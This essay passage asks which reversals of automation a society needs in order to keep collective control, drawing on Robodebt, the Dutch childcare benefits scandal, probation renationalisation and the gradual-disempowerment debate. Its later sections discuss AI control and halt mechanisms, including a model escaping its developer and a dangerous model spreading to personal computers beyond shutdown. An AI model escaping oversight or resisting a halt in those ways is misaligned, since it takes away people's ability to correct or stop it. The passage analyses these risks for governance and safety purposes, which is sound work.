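The second settlement was possible because the Commission had made thousands of documents public, many of which had not been available to the victims' lawyers in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The additional compensation is more than four times the first settlement, which shows how much usable records can be worth to people seeking redress.

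The money was the easiest thing to give back. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and both settlements were additional, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Eligible people who repaid some of a false debt can now choose a fixed A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer. In June the court expected all of those payments to be made by the end of July 2028, but in October the agency expected them only to start in mid-2028. The settlement also covers some relatives of people whose deaths the false debts contributed to. Beach wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

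### What Australia rebuilt and what it did not

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm. The government responded partly by hiring. In InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, said the government had created thousands of permanent posts. He was describing his own policy, and the number of posts doesn't show what power their holders have.

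A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its members must identify and report systemic problems in government decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. This addresses the weakness that let Robodebt continue despite so many lost appeals, but fixing a problem still depends on the agency concerned acting on the tribunal's report.

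The Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both ideas but has not carried them out, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney was promoting her own bill on the subject, but the news site BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 update still listed the framework as ongoing work. Meanwhile the government is introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support. Chaney complains in *Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat* (2026) that staff have little capacity to override them.

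Establishing who was responsible took more than six years from the end of the scheme. The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in October 2023 not to investigate. The anti-corruption body's inspector criticised its commissioner's part in that decision, and the body opened an investigation in February 2025, according to Accounting Times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's resulting *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and none by the other four, BTW Media reports.

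### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority. For more than a decade, the authority wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters, often over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the whole allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share of the costs could owe all €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model to choose claims for checking. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

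Australian claimants could win an appeal, although the agency then ignored the principle behind the ruling. Dutch parents often lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Switching off the model would not have helped them while that reading stood. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

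In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. It had already promised each wronged parent a flat €30,000 so that they would not have to wait for a full assessment. The authority initially expected about 26,000 victims, but roughly 70,000 parents applied. It has accepted more than 40,000 of them, and it was still dealing with claims for further losses five years after the promise.

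According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities took more than 2,000 children into care from families affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The count doesn't show how many of them would have stayed at home without the debts, but money can't give any of them those years back. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again, so its members evidently didn't think that paying the victims had repaired the institutions.

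### Taking probation back into public hands

Staffing and performance can lag behind a change of legal control, as they did when probation work in England and Wales returned to the public sector. Probation officers supervise people serving sentences outside prison. The government had outsourced much of this work rather than automated it, but it faced the same task of rebuilding a public service after handing over its work.

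In 2014 the UK government replaced 35 public probation trusts with a national service for high-risk offenders and 21 companies for the rest. The chief inspector of probation called the model "irredeemably flawed" in 2019. Most of the companies' supervision work in Wales returned to the public sector that year. England followed on 26 June 2021, when a single public service took over in both countries. Thousands of the companies' employees moved to the public service.

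Performance did not recover when ownership changed. By 2023, inspectors had rated only one of the 31 local units they had visited as good. The National Audit Office reported in October 2025 that the service had met 7 of its 27 targets in the previous financial year and was still short of qualified officers. Some of the poor performance had other causes, including the pandemic and early releases from crowded prisons, which gave officers more people to supervise. But new officers need training, and experienced officers have to set aside some of their own cases to train them. A service can therefore get worse before it improves, even when a government has fully restored its legal authority.

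The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude in 2026 is a more recent case of a public body giving up an AI system. But the Pentagon moved the work to other companies' models, so it did not have to reopen any closed offices.

### Whether the state still needs its citizens

In all these cases, people who wanted the institution repaired could put pressure on the government. Australian victims sued, and Dutch ministers resigned two months before an election. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this kind of pressure without anyone abolishing courts or elections.

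Their argument begins with the fact that a state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers and customers. Both therefore have a reason to treat people tolerably well, even when no law forces them to. If AI does most of the work and companies that run on AI pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens, even if no AI system seeks power. People can still vote, but a government risks less by disappointing them. Officials once had some power to refuse an unlawful order because the government could not carry it out without them, but software may now carry it out instead.

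Automation can weaken workers' power to make a state restore an institution. As a rough example, suppose a state's yearly revenue is 100, of which 80 depends on people's work, and restoring an independent tribunal would cost it 5. If a quarter of all workers strike for a year to demand the tribunal's return, the state loses 20, so giving in is cheaper. If AI has taken over most of the work and only 10 of the revenue depends on people, the same strike costs the state 2.5, so ignoring the strikers is cheaper.

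Restoring the tribunal costs no more under gradual disempowerment, but the people who want it back can no longer make the government pay for it. This makes the loss harder to reverse than an office closure, after which people outside the office can still make the government reopen it. To regain that leverage, they would need the cooperation of a government that no longer has much reason to listen to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls human disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A society with little influence today might still have those means.

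Oil states are the usual comparison, because their governments get much of their income without taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That looks wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments pay for extensive public services. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that redistribution itself gives a state leverage over its citizens. People who live on government payments may be comfortable but still afraid to oppose the government.

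David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects activism to be the only way left for people who cannot contribute economically to exert influence. According to Wiblin's summary of an August 2025 interview with him, democracies that tolerate millions of full-time activists may be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

The loss of expertise could make recovery harder still. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving their analysts from long-term planning to the latest crisis. Below some level of expertise, rebuilding would need years of funding, and in every budget round another use for the money would seem more urgent or more efficient. In the paper's simulations, human capacity becomes unrecoverable in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to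 contest decisions. The simulations model imaginary governments using AI more advanced than today's, so these dates are illustrative. The mechanism is more believable, and the probation service's shortage of officers is a mild example of how slowly expertise returns.

Robodebt partly counts against this argument. Its victims had claimed benefits, and the state did not depend much on their cooperation, but they still won refunds, an inquiry and two settlements. This took years, and they relied on courts, journalists and voters in a country whose government still needed most of its citizens to work. The case shows that law can protect people with little economic power while others have plenty, but not what happens when almost nobody has any.

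### Replies from protest, law and ownership

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy may organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The European Union's labour protections and China's political controls could also each slow or redirect AI in ways that the United States would not copy. Fear of losing control might lead people to change course before they lose it.

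This is a good objection to any claim that the slide would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. One of his modern examples is the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. They had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If a model could write the scripts well enough, the next strike would cost the studios much less. Protest may therefore work best before AI can replace the protesters.

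*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a different reply, based on ownership and formal power. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies, land and shares, and will receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at over 50% and give the proceeds to people. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI that shares people's aims could increase their effective control, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

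On this view, humans are unlikely to all lose power together unless AI systems have aims of their own that conflict with people's. Power would more probably end up with a small number of owners and officials. That would still leave ordinary citizens with much less influence. Someone who owns no shares would be in much the same position whether control had passed to AI systems or to a few hundred people who no longer listened to her. Ownership also depends on courts that will enforce it, and a tax depends on a government willing to collect it for the public.

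The essay suggests dealing with these problems as they emerge, because gradual change gives people time to understand it. That works only if people still have the power to respond when they notice a problem. *Position* instead proposes that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early seems safer, since a parliament can repeal an unnecessary tax more easily than powerless voters can obtain a necessary one. Even then, someone must be able to stop a later government from repealing the tax.

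### Evidence that would separate the views

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, but researchers disagree about what they show. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took much more of the income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets a large income from something other than its citizens' work. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay a lot of tax, so their government has always depended on them.

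Researchers could get better evidence by watching governments as AI spreads. They could measure the share of public revenue that depends on people's work, and how often and how quickly agencies change a practice after losing in court. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, agencies should make these changes less often and more slowly as that share falls, even where elections and laws stay the same. If voting and law are enough by themselves, the agencies' response should stay steady. Jedlička's account predicts more protest and growing differences between countries, but researchers would also need to record whether policy changed after the protests, because protests that don't change policy are compatible with both views.

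The reply that owning shares preserves people's influence needs a separate test. If it is right, people should keep more influence in countries where most households own shares than in countries where few do. Researchers could also test whether presidents still have real power by checking whether they can reject an AI system's recommendation without losing a war or an election. Those who can't are losing power in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

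All of these comparisons would be confounded. A government that already ignores its courts may also be quicker to automate its offices, so researchers would need records from before the automation began.

### Signs that an institution exists only on paper

A government's own progress report is weak evidence that it has restored an institution. As BTW Media points out about Robodebt, "implemented" means that officials completed an action as the government defined it. That doesn't show the new control would catch another unlawful scheme.

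A more direct test is whether officials use their power to overrule the software. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office accept 998 of every 1,000 recommendations. The software may be very good, or they may not be reading the files. A supervisor could find out by adding 50 test files with known mistakes to their caseload. If they catch 45, they are making real decisions, but if they catch 3, the software is still deciding the claims. The supervisor should also check how much time caseworkers have for each file, since someone with four minutes will probably accept whatever is on the screen.

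The number of appeals that claimants win doesn't show whether an agency has changed its practice. Robodebt's victims won many, but the agency continued the scheme. An auditor could take ten rulings against an agency and look for the same mistakes in decisions it made six months later. If the mistakes are still there, the tribunal is correcting individual cases without changing the agency's practice.

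Other signs are easier to spot. The organisation chart shows 200 posts, but 70 are vacant or filled by people on three-month contracts. The official named on a refusal letter has never seen the file. A claimant who asks for reasons receives a score or the same paragraph as everyone else.

A fall in complaints is easy to misread because it may mean either that the office now treats people fairly or that people have stopped expecting an answer. The office could ask a random sample of people it has refused why they did not appeal. If most say they thought the refusal was right, the office is probably working. If most say nobody would have listened, the office has not regained their trust.

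## Which reversals collective control needs

Rebuilding one benefits office can take years, and no society would have the resources to keep every automated service reversible. But many changes can be permanent without reducing people's ability to decide what happens next. Distinguishing these from the changes that threaten control requires a definition of control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This includes resetting goals, because some will fail and others will stop being worth pursuing. The paper's example is a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can take another road, book a later flight or, if there is a storm at her destination, call off the trip. Each change gives up a smaller goal to protect a larger one. If she sticks to her planned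 route, she may lose the whole holiday.

Losing control of something small therefore needn't mean losing control of something large. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it can no longer deliver on time. Chin and colleagues always specify who is in control and at what level. At the level of humanity, they mean the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People have used this capacity before. When scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

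Under this definition, people don't have to direct every AI system to remain in control. A country could let software run its ports, as long as it could still decide to use the ports differently and make that happen.

### A test for necessity

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. Recovery doesn't have to recreate today's institutions, and failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

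Together, these two ideas suggest that collective control needs a kind of reversal if a society without that kind of reversal would have no other way to change course.

Suppose a city uses AI to plan its bus routes and wants better service in poorer districts. It could give the system new instructions, buy a different system, or have its own planners draw up the routes by hand. The city needs the planners only if the first two options fail, for example because the supplier refuses to change the system and nobody else sells one.

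The answer therefore depends on what a society has already lost. The test should be applied to all the routes together, because if each were tested separately, the city could give up all three on the grounds that each had two alternatives. Routes can also share a weakness. If two routes each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If both depend on a cloud provider that is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that at least one works can't be above 95%. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, so a list of ten alternative products may contain only three independent ones.

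The test is separate from fairness. Australia owed refunds to the victims of Robodebt whether or not anybody's control over the future depended on those refunds. The test must specify whose control is at stake, because a means of reversal that only a government can use doesn't help citizens whom the government ignores.

People who accept the test can still disagree about what passes it. One position is that the power to halt AI is enough. Another is that a halt is usable only if people can live without the system. A third is that AI systems must be reversible but their consequences need not be, and a fourth is that societies can correct their mistakes by making new changes, without reversing old ones.

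### Whether the power to halt AI is enough

If people could always stop AI, it might seem that they could fix everything else later. The best-developed proposals for a way to do this come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers human extinction likely if AI continues on its present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments could build it without committing to use it.

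If governments did use it, they might first have to deal with an emergency, such as a model that had escaped from its developer. They would then impose a pause of months to years while they prepared a moratorium that could last decades. The halt would have to be global. It might also have to cover the use and further training of existing models, because one of them could already be dangerous.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and rates how ready the technology for each one was. Fifteen, including data centre inspections and tracking of chip shipments, faced no technological hurdles. Twelve needed significant work. The other eight, including chips that can prove their location, had no working prototype. These ratings are preliminary estimates from mid-2025 and don't measure whether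 governments would agree to the measures.

The ability to halt could also disappear before anyone uses it. Today's leading models need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. If better methods let developers train dangerous models on far fewer chips, or if more countries learn to make the chips, inspectors will have much more to find. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon.

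The main objection to relying on a halt is that it could leave an existing loss of control in place. If every company stopped training new models, a government that had replaced its caseworkers would still be without them, and it could go on automating other offices with the models it already had. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

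The best reply is that a halt provides time, which every slower reversal needs. Someone who must train for two years to replace an AI system has little hope of being hired if the system improves every few months, since each improvement gives managers another reason not to hire her. This is a good argument for having the power to halt, but it assumes that people will use the time to rebuild. If nobody trained caseworkers during a ten-year halt, the government would still depend on AI as much as before.

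Who controls the switch also matters, because a switch controlled by one government would increase that government's control and could reduce everyone else's. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but they rate the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium. They would reduce that risk through a treaty with the same obligations for every country.

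### Whether people can live without the system

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may have the authority to shut down a system but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Earlier bans on dangerous technology had less of this problem. Barnett and Scher note that banned technologies such as biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals often had only modest short-term benefits. They expect AI to be extremely useful well before it has to stop.

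This difficulty applies much more to using models than to training them. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 did not interrupt its customers' work. Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips, which a few dozen advanced plants produce. Rival countries could easily check that the plants were idle, and every service running on existing chips could continue. But the moratorium would achieve less the later it began. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

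At the other extreme, a dangerous model might have spread to personal computers. Barnett and colleagues don't know whether anyone could then shut it down. One option they suggest researching is shutting off parts of the electricity grid, which would also cut power to the homes and businesses there.

One can argue that a halt doesn't require a fallback, because people put up with a great deal when they see a danger. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools and most shops within weeks, with little preparation. A government that expected a disaster from its AI systems might likewise switch them off and let some services fail.

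However, those governments were able to keep food, electricity and hospitals going because the workers were still there and knew their jobs. The danger from a gradual loss of influence may also never look worse than a month of missed payments. A government with a poor fallback might therefore manage a halt in an emergency, but it probably wouldn't try otherwise.

### An agency that cannot use its off switch

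A hypothetical agency illustrates how one kind of reversal can depend on another. It arranges home care for a whole country, and an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a week for it. Of these, 2,000 concern people who are leaving hospital and can't wash or feed themselves. They can manage with help from relatives for two weeks at most. The other 8,000 are yearly reviews of existing care, which continues if nobody does the review.

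The government now wants officials to make the decisions. Switching off the system takes a day, but passing a law that gives officials the authority to decide takes nine months, and training them takes two years. If both start now, the agency will have a working replacement in two years. If it switches off the system more than two weeks before then, people will be left without care.

The agency has the formal power to stop the system in a day, but in practice it can't use this power for almost two years. In that time the system makes about another 200,000 urgent decisions. If the government waits for the law before it pays for any training, the delay grows to 33 months. The supplier can work this out too, and may raise its price.

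Suppose the agency has kept a hundred officials in reserve, each with the authority and skill to decide 20 urgent cases a week. Together they could handle all 2,000 urgent cases a week. The agency could then switch off the system immediately, leave the yearly reviews undone and train new staff without hurrying.

A smaller reserve allows only a temporary shutdown. Let *φ* be the share of urgent cases that the reserve can handle. If officials take the oldest cases first, then after *T* weeks they have reached the cases that arrived in week *φT*, which have been waiting for (1 − *φ*)*T* weeks. The wait reaches the two-week limit when

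*T* = 2 / (1 − *φ*).

The shutdown can last 2 weeks with no reserve, 4 weeks with 50 officials, 8 with 75, and 20 with 90. Even 98 officials give the agency only 100 weeks, slightly less than it needs to train their replacements. Half of a full reserve is therefore enough to investigate a fault, but the agency needs an almost full reserve to give up the system permanently.

The agency can reduce the work by using simpler rules. For example, it could give everyone over 80 who leaves hospital two visits a day for a month. If rules like this settled half the urgent cases, 50 officials could handle the rest. Some people would get more care than they needed, but nobody would have to wait for a decision.

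A reserve also fails if the agency neglects the law or the officials' skills. If only the software's decisions count legally, the agency would have to wait nearly nine months to switch it off, even with all 100 officials at their desks. Parliament could avoid this delay by passing the necessary law in advance, which is probably the cheapest preparation. If ten of the 100 officials have lost their skills through lack of practice, the agency can sustain a shutdown for only 20 weeks instead of indefinitely.

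### Reversible systems with irreversible consequences

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, considers AI systems that adapt while people use them. Careful design can prevent some unwanted results, but designers can't foresee everything, and some results depend on choices nobody has made yet. He therefore proposes "meta-values", rules for how a system may change over time, including reversibility and transparency. He would build them in so that later changes can't remove them. This proposal is more modest than requiring that society be able to undo whatever AI has done.

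A system might store earlier versions of itself so that people could restore one if the system developed badly. Van de Poel does not ask for all of the system's consequences to be reversible, because he thinks that would be unrealistic.

Restoring an old version of a system doesn't restore the circumstances in which it was used. The home-care agency could take an afternoon to reinstall the software it used three years ago, but this wouldn't bring back any officials, and the software would apply rules that parliament had since replaced. Van de Poel's definition of an AI system also includes the people who work with the technology and the institutional rules they follow, so a stored copy of the software preserves only one part of the system.

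In his defence, requiring every consequence to be reversible would rule out nearly any change, with or without AI. Besides asking for stored copies, he wants designers to leave people room to intervene while a system is in use, even though this may create new opportunities for misuse. He accepts that some machines should restrict their users, such as a chain saw that runs only when held with both hands. But if an AI system allowed no unplanned intervention, nobody could correct it when it developed in an unexpected way.

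His position works if it includes consequences that limit the agency's ability to change how it decides. When the agency wrongly refuses someone care for a month, nobody can give her that month back, but the agency can still change how it decides. When it dismisses the last official who can decide a case, it loses one way to make that change. Control doesn't require the agency to be able to undo the lost month, but it does require it to be able to regain an official who can decide cases, unless it has another way to replace the system.

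### Correcting forward

A society that dislikes the effects of a technology can also adopt something new instead of returning to what it had before. Governments protected the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators, because manufacturers switched to other chemicals. Similarly, Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, which hardly matters when shops sell matches. On this view, the home-care agency should replace its bad software with better software and not worry about the officials.

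This often makes sense, and it avoids bringing back the faults of the old arrangement. But correcting a mistake takes the same abilities as reversing it. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. Chin and colleagues call this a control loop, and each part can fail. Suppose the agency's software measures how well its own decisions turn out, a second model from the same supplier checks the results, and managers accept whatever both recommend. Errors that both models miss could then go uncorrected for years.

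A correction can also create a new problem. Some of the chemicals that replaced the ozone-depleting ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

That story also supports correcting forward, since governments noticed the second problem and acted on it. They could because scientists measured the atmosphere independently of the companies selling the chemicals, and because the ozone treaty could be amended. Correcting forward can therefore replace going back in most cases, as long as people can find faults and act on them without relying on the system they are trying to correct.

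Chin and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two, borrowed from the Peter Principle, the joke that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. An organisation would give an AI system more responsibility in small steps, and move it back one step when it did worse than whatever it had replaced. The method allows steady progress, but it works only if the organisation can return to the previous arrangement, so it has to keep some of its old staff and procedures for a while after each promotion.

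### Reversal by one firm or one country

What a country can achieve alone depends on whether it wants to stop using AI or stop developing it. It can go back to staffing its home-care agency with people even if its neighbours automate theirs, but it will have to raise taxes or spend less on other things.

A firm has less freedom. If an insurer pays €30 for its staff to settle a claim and its competitors pay €10 for AI to do it, the insurer must find customers who will pay more for a human decision or accept lower profits. A national law requiring human decisions from every insurer removes the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against insurers abroad.

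It is even harder for one country to stop development on its own. Barnett and Scher conclude that a halt by the United States would probably not be stable, because other countries would eventually develop dangerous systems themselves. It could still give countries more time to reach an international agreement. Since the United States would give up a lot by halting, doing so would also be good evidence that it took the danger seriously, which might make others more willing to negotiate. If the United States had little or no lead, it would need China to pause at the same time.

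As a rough guide, a country nine months ahead can stop for nine months before a rival that doesn't slow down catches up. The home-care agency needs that long for its law, but much longer to train its staff. The time is shorter if the country's engineers move abroad or the rival steals its models.

A country could also try to stop everyone else. So few plants make advanced AI chips that Barnett and colleagues think one state might, as a last resort, impose a moratorium on production by itself. They think this possibility could encourage rivals to reach an agreement first. But such a moratorium would hardly give the other countries collective control. It could also be dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage.

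Unilateral reversal may be most useful as insurance for other countries. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because it contains many peoples and institutions, which tend to fail for unrelated reasons. If one country keeps officials who can run a care agency without AI, they can teach officials elsewhere after every other country has lost the skill. By the necessity test, that country would be keeping reversal possible for countries that had given up their own means of it. Other countries could also learn from it what such a service costs.

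### The kinds of reversal compared

The table applies the test to the four kinds of reversal, some of which are split because their parts are in very different condition. All entries in the second and third columns are judgements. The last column shows whether each condition is a finding, meaning there is direct evidence for it, or a judgement.

| Kind of reversal | What control requires | Does functional restoration suffice? | Condition in late 2026 | Basis |
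|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: stopping a system its developer hosts | Power to stop any system that does essential work | Yes, an equivalent earlier system will do | Available | Finding: developers have withdrawn models within hours or days |
| Physical: halting dangerous development worldwide | A halt long enough for slower reversals | Yes, any effective method will do | Untested | Judgement: companies have paused, but the world has not |
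| Physical: recalling published weights | Recall only of models that could block a change of course | No, every copy has to go | Lost | Finding: no complete list of holders exists |
| Economic: changing supplier | An independent supplier, or a fallback without AI | Yes | Costly | Finding: the Pentagon needed about seven months |
| Economic: doing without AI | Cover for essential cases before people come to harm | Yes, even at lower quality | Untested | Judgement: known cases involve single organisations |
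| Institutional: restoring a public body | A body that can decide, enforce its decisions and answer for them | Yes, a new body can replace an old one | Costly | Finding: redress for Robodebt is still unfinished |
| Institutional: restoring citizens' leverage | Some means of making a government act | Yes, through work, votes or courts | Available | Judgement: states still depend on most people's work |
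| Epistemic: regaining skills | Enough people to run fallbacks, teach and check AI's work | Yes | Untested | Judgement: studies of recovery are few and small |
| Epistemic: withdrawing published information | Usually nothing | No, copies keep the information available | Lost | Finding: people can keep and repost copies |
| Epistemic: recovering a baseline from before AI | Some way to detect change without relying on the system | Partly, since new records show only later changes | Lost where nobody kept records | Judgement: few organisations are likely to have tested staff first |

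The entry on published weights is the easiest to dispute. People can still pass laws, hire staff and switch suppliers while strangers have copies of capable models, so being unable to recall the weights has not ended collective control so far. That would change if a published model let anyone who had it defeat any attempt at regulation. Barnett and Scher ask, but do not answer, how widely AI would have to spread before an Off Switch became impossible, and a society has to answer that question before each release.

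Restoring a public body is costly but possible today, and it may be the kind of reversal that collective control needs most. A company can withdraw its own model, but if it refuses, someone else must have the authority to order the withdrawal. Someone must also pay for a fallback years before anyone uses it.

Citizens' leverage is the most uncertain of the entries marked "available" because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, it may weaken once governments depend less on people's work.
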